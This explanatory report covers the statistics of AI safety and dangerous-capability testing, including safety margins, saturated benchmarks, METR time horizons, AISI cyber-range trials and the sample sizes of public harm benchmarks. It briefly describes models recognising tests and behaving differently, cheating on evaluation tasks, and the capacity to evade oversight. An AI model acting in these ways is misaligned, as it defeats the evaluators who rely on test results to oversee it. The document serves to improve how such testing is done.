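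Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* v3.1 adds another level of warning, called Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger a "proportionate" assessment when a risk becomes significant but is not yet critical. One of them covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to evade oversight and to understand its own circumstances. The lower threshold catches more models, but because the assessment only has to be "proportionate", Google can decide how much to do about each one.

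The safety margin is the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level, and it has to cover several kinds of error. Random variation in scores is the easiest to account for. Suppose the critical level is a true success rate of 50 percent, the alert threshold is 30 percent, and the model attempts each of 50 tasks once. A model at the critical level would score below the alert threshold only about 0.1 percent of the time.

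Weak elicitation, meaning too little work on the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do, is much harder to allow for. If it halves the same model's success rate to 25 percent, the model stays below the alert threshold 75 percent of the time. Running more tasks makes a missed alert more likely, because the score then varies less around 25 percent. Reviewing its first year under its framework, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, although it thought the risk of substantial underestimation was low.

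Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the test machines alone could change a coding agent's score by more than the few points that often separate the top models. This matters more in a dangerous-capability test than in a comparison between models, because a machine with too little memory, like a broken task, makes the model look safer.

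The margin must also cover improvement before the next test. Evaluators look for precursors, abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, and stop development if they find any. This works only if reaching the full capability takes enough additional time and computing power for someone to notice the precursor first, which *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies as an unstated assumption of such tests.

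Margins can be far too small for the jumps in capability between models. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5, released in June 2026, found and exploited software vulnerabilities in 88.4 percent of attempts, compared with 8.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. (Anthropic says its safeguards hold Fable 5 to about the level of Opus 4.8, so the higher figure presumably describes the model without them.) The Opus 4.8 results alone would not have triggered an alert threshold of 20, 40 or 60 percent. Anthropic did have a warning from another model, since Claude Mythos Preview had scored only modestly below Mythos 5 two months earlier. The case suggests that a developer should base its margin on the largest jump it has seen between models, including unreleased ones.

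Suppose a company derives a margin from these errors, starting from a critical success rate of 50 percent. It subtracts 12 points for chance with 50 tasks at 95 percent confidence, another 10 if better elicitation has typically added that much, and 15 if scores have risen that much between tests. The alert threshold is then 13 percent. With 200 tasks, the allowance for chance falls to 6 points and the threshold rises to 19 percent. Adding more tasks could not raise it above 25 percent, because the other two allowances don't depend on the number of tasks. These figures are invented, but a company with records of past models could replace them with real ones.

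Anthropic's first policy included a numerical margin, a "6x scaling buffer" meant to leave room for a model to grow sixfold in scale before reaching the next danger level. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and "rough predictions" instead. In the same review, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. If progress is steady, a longer interval needs a larger margin. By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release without stronger safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

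In 2024 Anthropic considered the missing buffer a minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says its misalignment analysis is limited partly because relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, no margin based on past growth is entirely safe, and the best protection is to test more often.

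"Safety margin" has a second meaning in these reports, which is how cautiously a safeguard is set. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while it worked on reducing false positives from its classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden requests. With a wider margin, the classifiers block more borderline requests, so fewer attackers get through but more users with harmless requests are refused. A developer can measure both rates on real traffic, which makes this margin easier to justify than one on a capability score.

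### When a test is saturated

A capability test can reassure people only while models do badly on it. Once a model solves nearly every task, the test is saturated, and the score can no longer rule out the capability or show how far it extends beyond the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and 42.4 percent on a harder test called ExploitGym. New vulnerabilities are a good remedy for one cause of saturation, since the model can't have seen them in training. The lower score still isn't reassuring, because an attacker who succeeds against 39 percent of recent vulnerabilities is very capable. If the chance were the same for each vulnerability, an attacker who made five attempts at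 one of them would succeed at least once 92 percent of the time.

Despite the lower scores, OpenAI classified Astra in its *Safety overview* (2026) as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and said that it had significantly strengthened its protections. The written threshold refers to "many well-protected systems", and no benchmark score translates directly into "many". The example shows a danger in replacing easy tests with hard ones. If a test is so difficult that every model fails, a model may become dangerous well before it can pass.

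Anthropic's biology tests had the same problem. According to *Section 2*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks with a threshold of 0.80. On a multiple-format virology test, it scored 0.574, compared with an expert baseline of 0.221. These tests can't rule out that the model knows as much virology as an expert. The difference between 0.81 and 0.80 hardly matters, because a score of 0.79 would have been almost as worrying. A cautious evaluator would treat any score whose interval includes the threshold as having reached it.

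When a test is saturated, a company can assume that the model has the capability and apply the safeguards, as Anthropic does for CB-1. This removes the risk of a false pass, but if the assumption is wrong, legitimate biologists face more refusals. For the higher threshold, CB-2, where the safeguards would be more burdensome, Anthropic relies largely on trials with people. In a review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR raises the dependence on such labour-intensive evaluations as an issue. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it found was an RNA sequence design test, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8.

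Comparing a new model with an earlier one takes less work than examining it in full. If Mythos 5.1 fell below a danger threshold and Opus 5.5 is only slightly more capable, then Opus 5.5 probably falls below it too. This argument is sound once, but when it is repeated, a series of small improvements can cross the threshold even though no single one appears to. If each release improves by 20 percent on the last, four releases about double the capability. Mowshowitz calls the latest biology results a modest improvement, compares the situation to a frog in slowly heating water, and doubts that the method will identify in advance the model that crosses the threshold. A developer could avoid most of this problem by comparing every new model with the last one it examined thoroughly, and by deciding beforehand how much improvement would require another full examination.

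### Tests of unwanted behaviour

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers try hard to make it succeed. Other tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives its user or helps with a harmful request. Rare failures are the main concern in these tests, because a single model may handle billions of queries a day, as Anthropic has pointed out, while an evaluation covers thousands. In a capability test, elicitation with better tools and prompts raises the model's success rate until success is easy to observe, but a tester who pushes a model into misbehaving learns little about how often it does so unprompted.

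Anthropic's summary of the results for Claude Opus 5.5 consists mostly of comparisons with other models. The model gave harmless responses to single prompts slightly less often than Claude Opus 5. In longer conversations, its results improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Its results on election integrity were slightly lower than its predecessor's but "within the margin of error".

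A difference within the margin of error may still be real. Suppose the older model fails on 1 percent of prompts and each model answers a separate set of 1,000. The newer model's failure rate would have to reach about 2.7 percent for the comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Smaller tests are even more likely to miss a real increase, which makes the newer model look better than it is. To show that a model is no worse, a developer therefore has to choose the largest increase it would accept and run enough trials to rule that increase out.

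Comparisons also require that the test stay the same. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations, noted this in the system card and added Astra's results on the new versions. Rerunning an old model on a new test is good practice because it gives later models' scores a baseline for comparison.

More trials don't help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an analysis of the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, cheema (2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored a transcript 6 or more when awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice. The share was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35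 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema finds the wording of the results confusing, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves in those 43 percent of transcripts and behaves normally in the rest, so only 57 percent of the trials carry information about real use. A developer would then need 525 clean trials instead of 299 to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and 1,000 clean trials would give an upper bound of 0.53 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Differences in test awareness could also look like progress. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2 misbehaved equally often when unaware of a test, Mythos 5.2 would appear 16 percent better just because it recognised more of the tests. The correction would have to be larger still if awareness is concentrated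 in the scenarios that most tempt a model to misbehave.

### Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends how to design, run and report safety evaluations. It distinguishes them from capability tests and defines them by whether a response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. According to the paper, when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built", so the claim can be no sounder than those evaluations.

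*What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme on how AI affects users, suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple tests with one prompt and one response, and at least 100 for complex conversations with several turns. It describes these numbers as a rough guide. The minimum is lower for long conversations because experts have to write and check them, which costs more. These conversations are also more realistic, and Anthropic wants risk to escalate over the course of them, so serious failures may be more likely. Yet if a test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 percent with 100 items, ten times the 0.3 percent with 1,000.

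The guidance calls for distinct items, which guards against near-duplicates padding the test. It also recommends averaging scores over several attempts per evaluation to reduce variation between runs. Averages are suitable for comparing models, but they don't show whether a few items cause all the failures. Reporting the lowest-scoring items alongside the average would show this without more testing.

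Researchers should also include cases of different severity and report each level separately. This avoids the fault in China's content test, where all failures count equally, but it leaves fewer items for each level. If 1,000 items are split evenly over four levels and there are no failures at the most severe level, the upper bound on the failure rate for that level is 1.2 percent. An evaluator who cares mainly about severe harm should put most of the items at that level.

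The guidance treats saturation as a fault, meaning that the questions are so easy that leading models barely differ. For safety tests, it is only partly a fault. If every model answers 1,000 realistic prompts safely, the test can't rank them, but it still bounds each model's failure rate on similar prompts, which a saturated capability test does not do.

Anthropic's own recent reports only partly follow this advice. The Opus 5.5 card covers both harmful responses and the refusal of harmless requests, distinguishes single prompts from longer conversations and mentions a margin of error. But its agent tests left out the safeguards that users encounter, although the guidance says that the test environment should match the setting the claim is about. Leaving them out is defensible because it shows how the model behaves if the safeguards fail, but it makes the results a poor estimate of failure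 rates in the product. The guidance also calls for enough information for a third party to reproduce a result, and cheema objects that readers of the Mythos 5.2 audit can't even work out how common evaluation awareness was.

The wellbeing guidance tells researchers to define what counts as a pass or a fail, but it proposes no failure rate at which a developer should withhold a model from release. A researcher could follow all of it, find that a model gives harmful answers to 12 of 1,000 prompts, and have no basis for saying whether the model should be released.

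## Dangerous-capability tests by outside evaluators

Developers also let outside organisations test their models, sometimes before release. METR, a non-profit, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. In the United States, CAISI evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026, according to NIST.

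The table compares three evaluations from 2026. METR measured the length of the software tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete. AISI had Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. AISI also worked with Irregular, a cybersecurity testing specialist, to find out how much better models do with more tokens, the fragments of text they read and write.

| | METR, Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI, Claude Mythos Preview | AISI and Irregular, several models |
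|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | About 230 software tasks | One 32-step network attack | Some of each organisation's private cyber tasks |
| Attempts per item | Usually 6 to 8 | 10 | Not stated |
| Limit per attempt | A token and time limit | 100 million tokens | 50 million tokens (AISI) or 1,000 turns (Irregular) |
| Scoring | Pass or fail | Steps completed | Pass or fail |
| Pass threshold | None | None | None |
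| Stated uncertainty | 95% interval | Range from worst to best run | Samples too small for precise rates |

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

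METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody has completed a task, it uses an estimated time. It then tries out tools and settings for the model on a small set of development tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Software scores the results, and reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated.

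In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) described how it turns these results into a horizon. The suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, usually with eight attempts per task. If a task takes a person time t, METR models the chance of success as

1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

For each model, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

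To get the horizon for another success rate, p, METR sets the formula equal to p and solves for t:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For the 80 percent horizon, the term in brackets is 1/4. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, values close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon is about 1.2 hours.

METR computes the confidence interval by resampling its data. It draws task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons form the interval.

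### Why 50 and 80 percent, but not 99

The curve is steepest at 50 percent, so errors in the measured success rates change the horizon least there. With the values above, lowering the required success rate from 50 to 49 percent lengthens the horizon by 7 percent, while lowering it from 99 to 98 percent more than triples the horizon, from 20 to 66 seconds.

The 80 percent horizon is closer to what users need, but it comes from the same two fitted numbers, so it is not an independent measurement. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) calls it "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". In the March analysis, reasonable alternative curves could raise recent models' 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. The next table shows the effect of a change of about that size at higher success rates if the 50 percent horizon stays at 12 hours.

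| Required success rate | Horizon with β = 0.6 | Horizon with β = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.4 seconds | 13 seconds |

Doubling the 80 percent horizon makes the 99 percent horizon about ten times as long. Both 99 percent figures depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, so neither is a real measurement.

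The fitted curve matches results on easy tasks poorly. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures make the curve shallower. METR tested the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

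According to METR's note on limitations, measuring a 99 percent horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. That is more than METR's whole suite contains, and close to the 299 trials without a failure needed to show that a failure rate is below 1 percent. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1 percent of the tasks be faulty. If mistakes made 2 percent of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's estimated 99 percent horizon would be zero.

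Six or eight attempts per task are also too few to show that a model can do that task reliably. Six successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 percent. METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50 and 80 percent. That may be right, but users cannot work out from a trend how long a task they can safely give a model today.

For dangerous capabilities, success rates below 50 percent also matter, because an attacker can often retry. The formula gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 467 hours at a 10 percent success rate. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so this estimate is no better supported than the one at 99 percent.

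Retrying also helps less than a 50 percent success rate suggests. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How uncertain the horizons are

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says the estimate is noisy because there are few very long tasks and METR more often has to guess how long people would take to do them. When METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

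More attempts at the same tasks would not narrow the interval much because, according to METR, the main source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of that drop came from removing a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well.

The interval also treats the human times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would matter far more, moving the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis.

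The time a task takes humans is not always a good guide to how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, fitting a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

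By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Because people have to judge such work, running many trials is harder than with tasks that software can score.

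### A level of concern in words

METR's pre-release reports on Anthropic's models focus on whether a model could automate AI research and development. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not establish the bound. Doing so requires tasks the model fails, and METR said it would need to develop more of them.

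METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably "unable to fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". This is the closest the summary comes to stating a level of concern, and it doesn't specify a number of hours or a success rate. METR based its conclusion on the tests, background trends and some information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information.

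METR's January note uses a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, for a forecast, not as a danger threshold. A simple extrapolation of the long-run trend would reach that horizon in 2030. It would be a poor threshold for the older suite because it is ten times the length at which METR considers that suite's measurements unreliable.

The later reports rely even more on evidence from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with a staff member, and on what it already knew about trends and earlier models. It also ran a few tests of its own. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one machine-learning task and information from Anthropic.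 Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. Outsiders can't calculate a false-pass rate for these verdicts or for Anthropic's own judgements.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model has to break into. One range, "The Last Ones," has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

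The exact 95 percent confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is 7 to 65 percent. The lower end is the success rate that would give a 2.5 percent chance of three or more successes, and the upper end is the rate that would give the same chance of three or fewer. Here are the intervals for other results, with one-sided bounds for a perfect or zero score.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Success rates compatible with the result |
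|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 26% |
| 1 | 0.3 to 45% |
| 3 | 7 to 65% |
| 6 | 26 to 88% |
| 10 | 74 to 100% |

These wide intervals don't undermine AISI's main conclusion that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, because one genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something. Showing that it can't would take far more than ten failed attempts.

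Ten attempts are also too few for most comparisons. Opus 4.6 never completed the range in its ten attempts. If the two models were equally good and 3 of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from the same model 21 percent of the time. The average number of steps is better evidence that Mythos Preview is stronger, since it uses every attempt.

The shaded areas in AISI's chart of those averages show the range from each model's worst run to its best. This range tends to widen as runs are added, whereas a confidence interval narrows. Some models had 15 runs at low budgets and only five at high ones, so the width of the shaded areas doesn't reliably show how certain the averages are.

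Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. According to Tokenfeed, a later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. The rise from three to six successes on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least that uneven would occur 37 percent of the time.

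By December, AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the results describe the models' capabilities, not what the public can get from them. A perfect record in five runs would put the lower bound on the success rate at 55 percent, compared with 74 percent for ten in ten. Excluding unfinished runs makes the success rate too high if the model was more likely to be failing in those runs.

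### Longer attempts or more of them

A model may fail a task only because it ran out of tokens. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular found a similar pattern when it allowed its agents 1,000 turns.

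In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add a little over 5 points. A modest gain on a hard task can therefore require a very large budget.

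"The Last Ones" shows why extra attempts can't always replace a larger token budget for each attempt. No model in a later AISI study solved it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents…*. If AISI had spent its billion tokens on 100 attempts of 10 million each, instead of ten attempts of 100 million, it would probably have seen no successes and calculated an upper bound of 3 percent on the success rate. That bound would be correct for 10-million-token attempts, but badly misleading about a model that succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at 100 million.

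Shorter attempts can still be better when a task is feasible within the limit. In AISI's example, the success rate is 5 percent with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If these rates apply to every task, a tester with 100 million tokens to use on one task has a 92 percent chance of at least one success from 50 short attempts, but a 51 percent chance from two long attempts. But if the 5 percent is an average over a few tasks that the model always solves and many that it never does, repeating the short attempts gains nothing. A tester who doesn't know which case applies should make at least a few long attempts on every task before using the rest of the budget on repeats.

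The token budget can change a model's measured time horizon by more than sampling error does. The Decoder reports that the horizon of the leading models rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. METR's usual error bars are a factor of about two in each direction, according to its January note. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with horizons doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91.

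These gains did not appear on a set of medical tasks, where all the models' performance levelled off within the standard budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. It also notes that METR's results may not show the same gains for all software tasks.

AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets and looks for the point where a larger budget stops helping. Irregular proposes a related measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong attempts that would fail anyway. For a dangerous capability, the budget with the lowest cost per success may still be too low, since a well-funded attacker could be willing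 to pay far more for one success.

### Why the counts are small

Computing costs explain only some of the small trial counts. AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026), which draws on AISI's paper about the range tests, says that the best Opus 4.6 run with 100 million tokens cost about $80 and took 10 hours. At that price, 299 attempts on one range would cost about $24,000. A government institute could afford this for one pair of model and range, but perhaps not for every pair. In another exercise, AISI made 122 runs with seven models on two ranges, or about nine per pair.

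Open-ended research tasks can cost much more. In one METR study, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model and could each spend up to $10,000, according to The Decoder. At that price, 299 attempts would cost about $3 million if each used the full amount.

Outside evaluators also get little time with a model before release. METR's usual time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, tasks need repairs and several people have to review suspicious runs. The 10 business days that METR had for Mythos 5.1 would barely have covered one such evaluation. Earlier access to a finished model, or an agreement to keep testing after release, would help more than money alone.

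Long tasks are also scarce. AISI had only six cyber tasks of eight hours or more for its own time-horizon estimates, and few measurements of how long humans took on them. Writing such a task and paying experts to attempt it costs far more than running a model on it again.

### What reading transcripts adds

Evaluators can also defend small trial counts by arguing that they learn more from a close look at a few attempts than from a long list of passes and failures. AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and its reasons for analysing transcripts, which record what an agent did at each step. For example, in AISI's "Cooling Tower" test, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. More failures at the same point would not have taught evaluators anything further about that ability.

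METR's reviewers look for successes that a model obtained by cheating and for failures caused by a token limit. They noticed that Mythos 5 sometimes misread nuanced instructions and, in an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. Unlike a success rate, those observations suggest what to test next.

This defence is convincing when the aim is to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't cover how often the model does it. If a model does something harmful in 1 percent of runs, ten transcripts have only a 10 percent chance of including a case, however carefully someone reads them. With 122 transcripts, the chance is 71 percent. Better elicitation doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs either. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently in real use, which weakens any inference from test results to real use.

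### Reporting enough to check the result

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting, and developers can use it as a checklist. It responds to published reports that often gave outsiders too little information to judge the tests' quality.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with these criteria. All three reports came out before the standard, so any gaps reflect ordinary practice at the time rather than a failure to follow an agreed rule. According to the paper, several developers already share many details with government institutes and other outside organisations, so some evaluators may know much more about a test than the public does.

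To calculate how easily a dangerous model could pass, a reader needs the number of items, the attempts per item, the budget for each attempt, the number of successes and the pass threshold. AISI's report on "The Last Ones" gives all of these except a threshold. METR's summary for Mythos 5 gives the number of tasks, but not how many attempts the model had at each, what limits applied or how many it solved.

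## Eight public safety test sets measured against rare harms

METR and AISI write many of their own tasks, but anyone can also test a model on public sets of harmful requests. Developers and researchers cite the results as evidence that a model is safe. In July 2026, Kaur audited eight public test sets, the largest with 2,100 items, to find which failure rates they could rule out. On AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, a model that does harm once in 1,000 trials would show no failures 59 percent of the time.

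Kaur's calculation uses only the number of items and an assumed failure rate, so it required no model runs and applies to any test set of the same size.

### What a clean result could miss

The table shows five of the eight sets. It assumes independent trials, one per item, and a perfect grader.

| Test set | Items | Chance of a clean result if the model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Upper bound after a clean result |
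|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8% | 78% | 98% | 1.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4% | 73% | 97% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2% | 67% | 96% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 95% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (short Chinese version) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12% | 81% | 0.14% |

Every set except XSTest keeps the false-pass rate below 5 percent for a model that fails once in 100 trials. None of the eight is large enough to do so for a model that fails once in 1,000, which requires 2,995 items. Kaur concludes that these sets are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. She calls the view that safety benchmarks are worthless an overcorrection.

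Two of the sets, XSTest and SafetyBench, don't measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should answer, so they test for over-refusal. SafetyBench is multiple-choice. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), the full version has 11,435 questions and tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour, which is different from avoiding it. The short Chinese version also excludes questions with highly sensitive keywords. Kaur puts all eight sets on one scale because people cite them all in support of the same kind of claim. That is a fair reason to compare their sizes, but the 12 percent in the table is the false-pass rate for 2,100 harmful prompts, which SafetyBench does not contain.

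AdvBench also has less variety than its 520 prompts suggest. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that more than 45 percent of the prompts were nearly identical to at least one other. By a looser criterion for similarity, only about 11 percent were unique, compared with nearly 94 percent in a sample of school mathematics problems of the same size. Suppose that the other 89 percent came in groups of five and that a model always handled a whole group the same way. AdvBench would then have an effective sample size of about 150, and a model that fails once in 100 trials would get a clean result 22 percent of the time instead of 0.5 percent. The actual reduction in sample size is probably smaller, since similar wording doesn't guarantee the same response, but AdvBench may well miss the 5 percent standard that it appears to meet easily.

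Developers can run larger tests in private. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude models. Another model checked the sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. If the sessions were independent, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 sessions would have a 1.7 percent chance of never appearing, and one that occurs once in 10,000 would have a 66 percent chance.

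The failure rates in the audit are assumptions. Kaur uses 1 percent as the typical rate for a leading model and acknowledges that published estimates are sparse. Golchin and Wetter tested ten models and found average rates of harmful answers of 3.9 percent on AdvBench, 3.5 percent on StrongREJECT and 10.6 percent on HarmBench. A model with a rate of 3.9 percent would fail about 20 of AdvBench's prompts, so the set is easily large enough for such a model. When a safer model has no failures, the result is hard to interpret.

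### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur measures the evidence in a clean result with the likelihood ratio from the first section, the factor by which a result multiplies the odds that a model is unacceptable. If an unacceptable model has a failure rate of p₁ and an acceptable one p₀, this evidence ratio after n clean trials is

((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^n

A ratio of 1 means that the test was uninformative, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

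With a rate of 0.1 percent for the unacceptable model and 0.05 percent for the acceptable one, the unacceptable model gets a clean result on AdvBench 59.4 percent of the time and the acceptable one 77.1 percent of the time. The ratio is 0.594 / 0.771, or 0.77. If the model was equally likely to be either before the test, a clean result lowers the chance that it is unacceptable from 50 percent to 44 percent.

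The change is so small partly because the two rates are close together. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one because safety reports most often claim a 50 percent reduction. But even if the acceptable model never failed, the ratio would be 0.59 and the chance would fall only to 37 percent. With 520 prompts, a clean result is not strong evidence against a failure rate of 0.1 percent, whatever acceptable rate is chosen.

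The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and she claims no novelty for it. It is a special case of a 1983 result on medical studies with no adverse events. It is useful because a developer can calculate the ratio before running a test, while there is still time to make the test larger.

### When no failures is stronger evidence than one

Kaur shows that whether one observed failure tells us more than many clean trials depends on the failure rate. For a test with 520 prompts, the next table shows how each result changes the odds that a model is unacceptable.

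| Unacceptable and acceptable rates | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Divides the odds by 14 | Divides them by 6.8 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | Divides by 3.7 | Divides by 1.8 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | Divides by 1.7 | Multiplies by 1.2 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Divides by 1.3 | Multiplies by 1.5 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | Divides by 1.03 | Multiplies by 1.9 |

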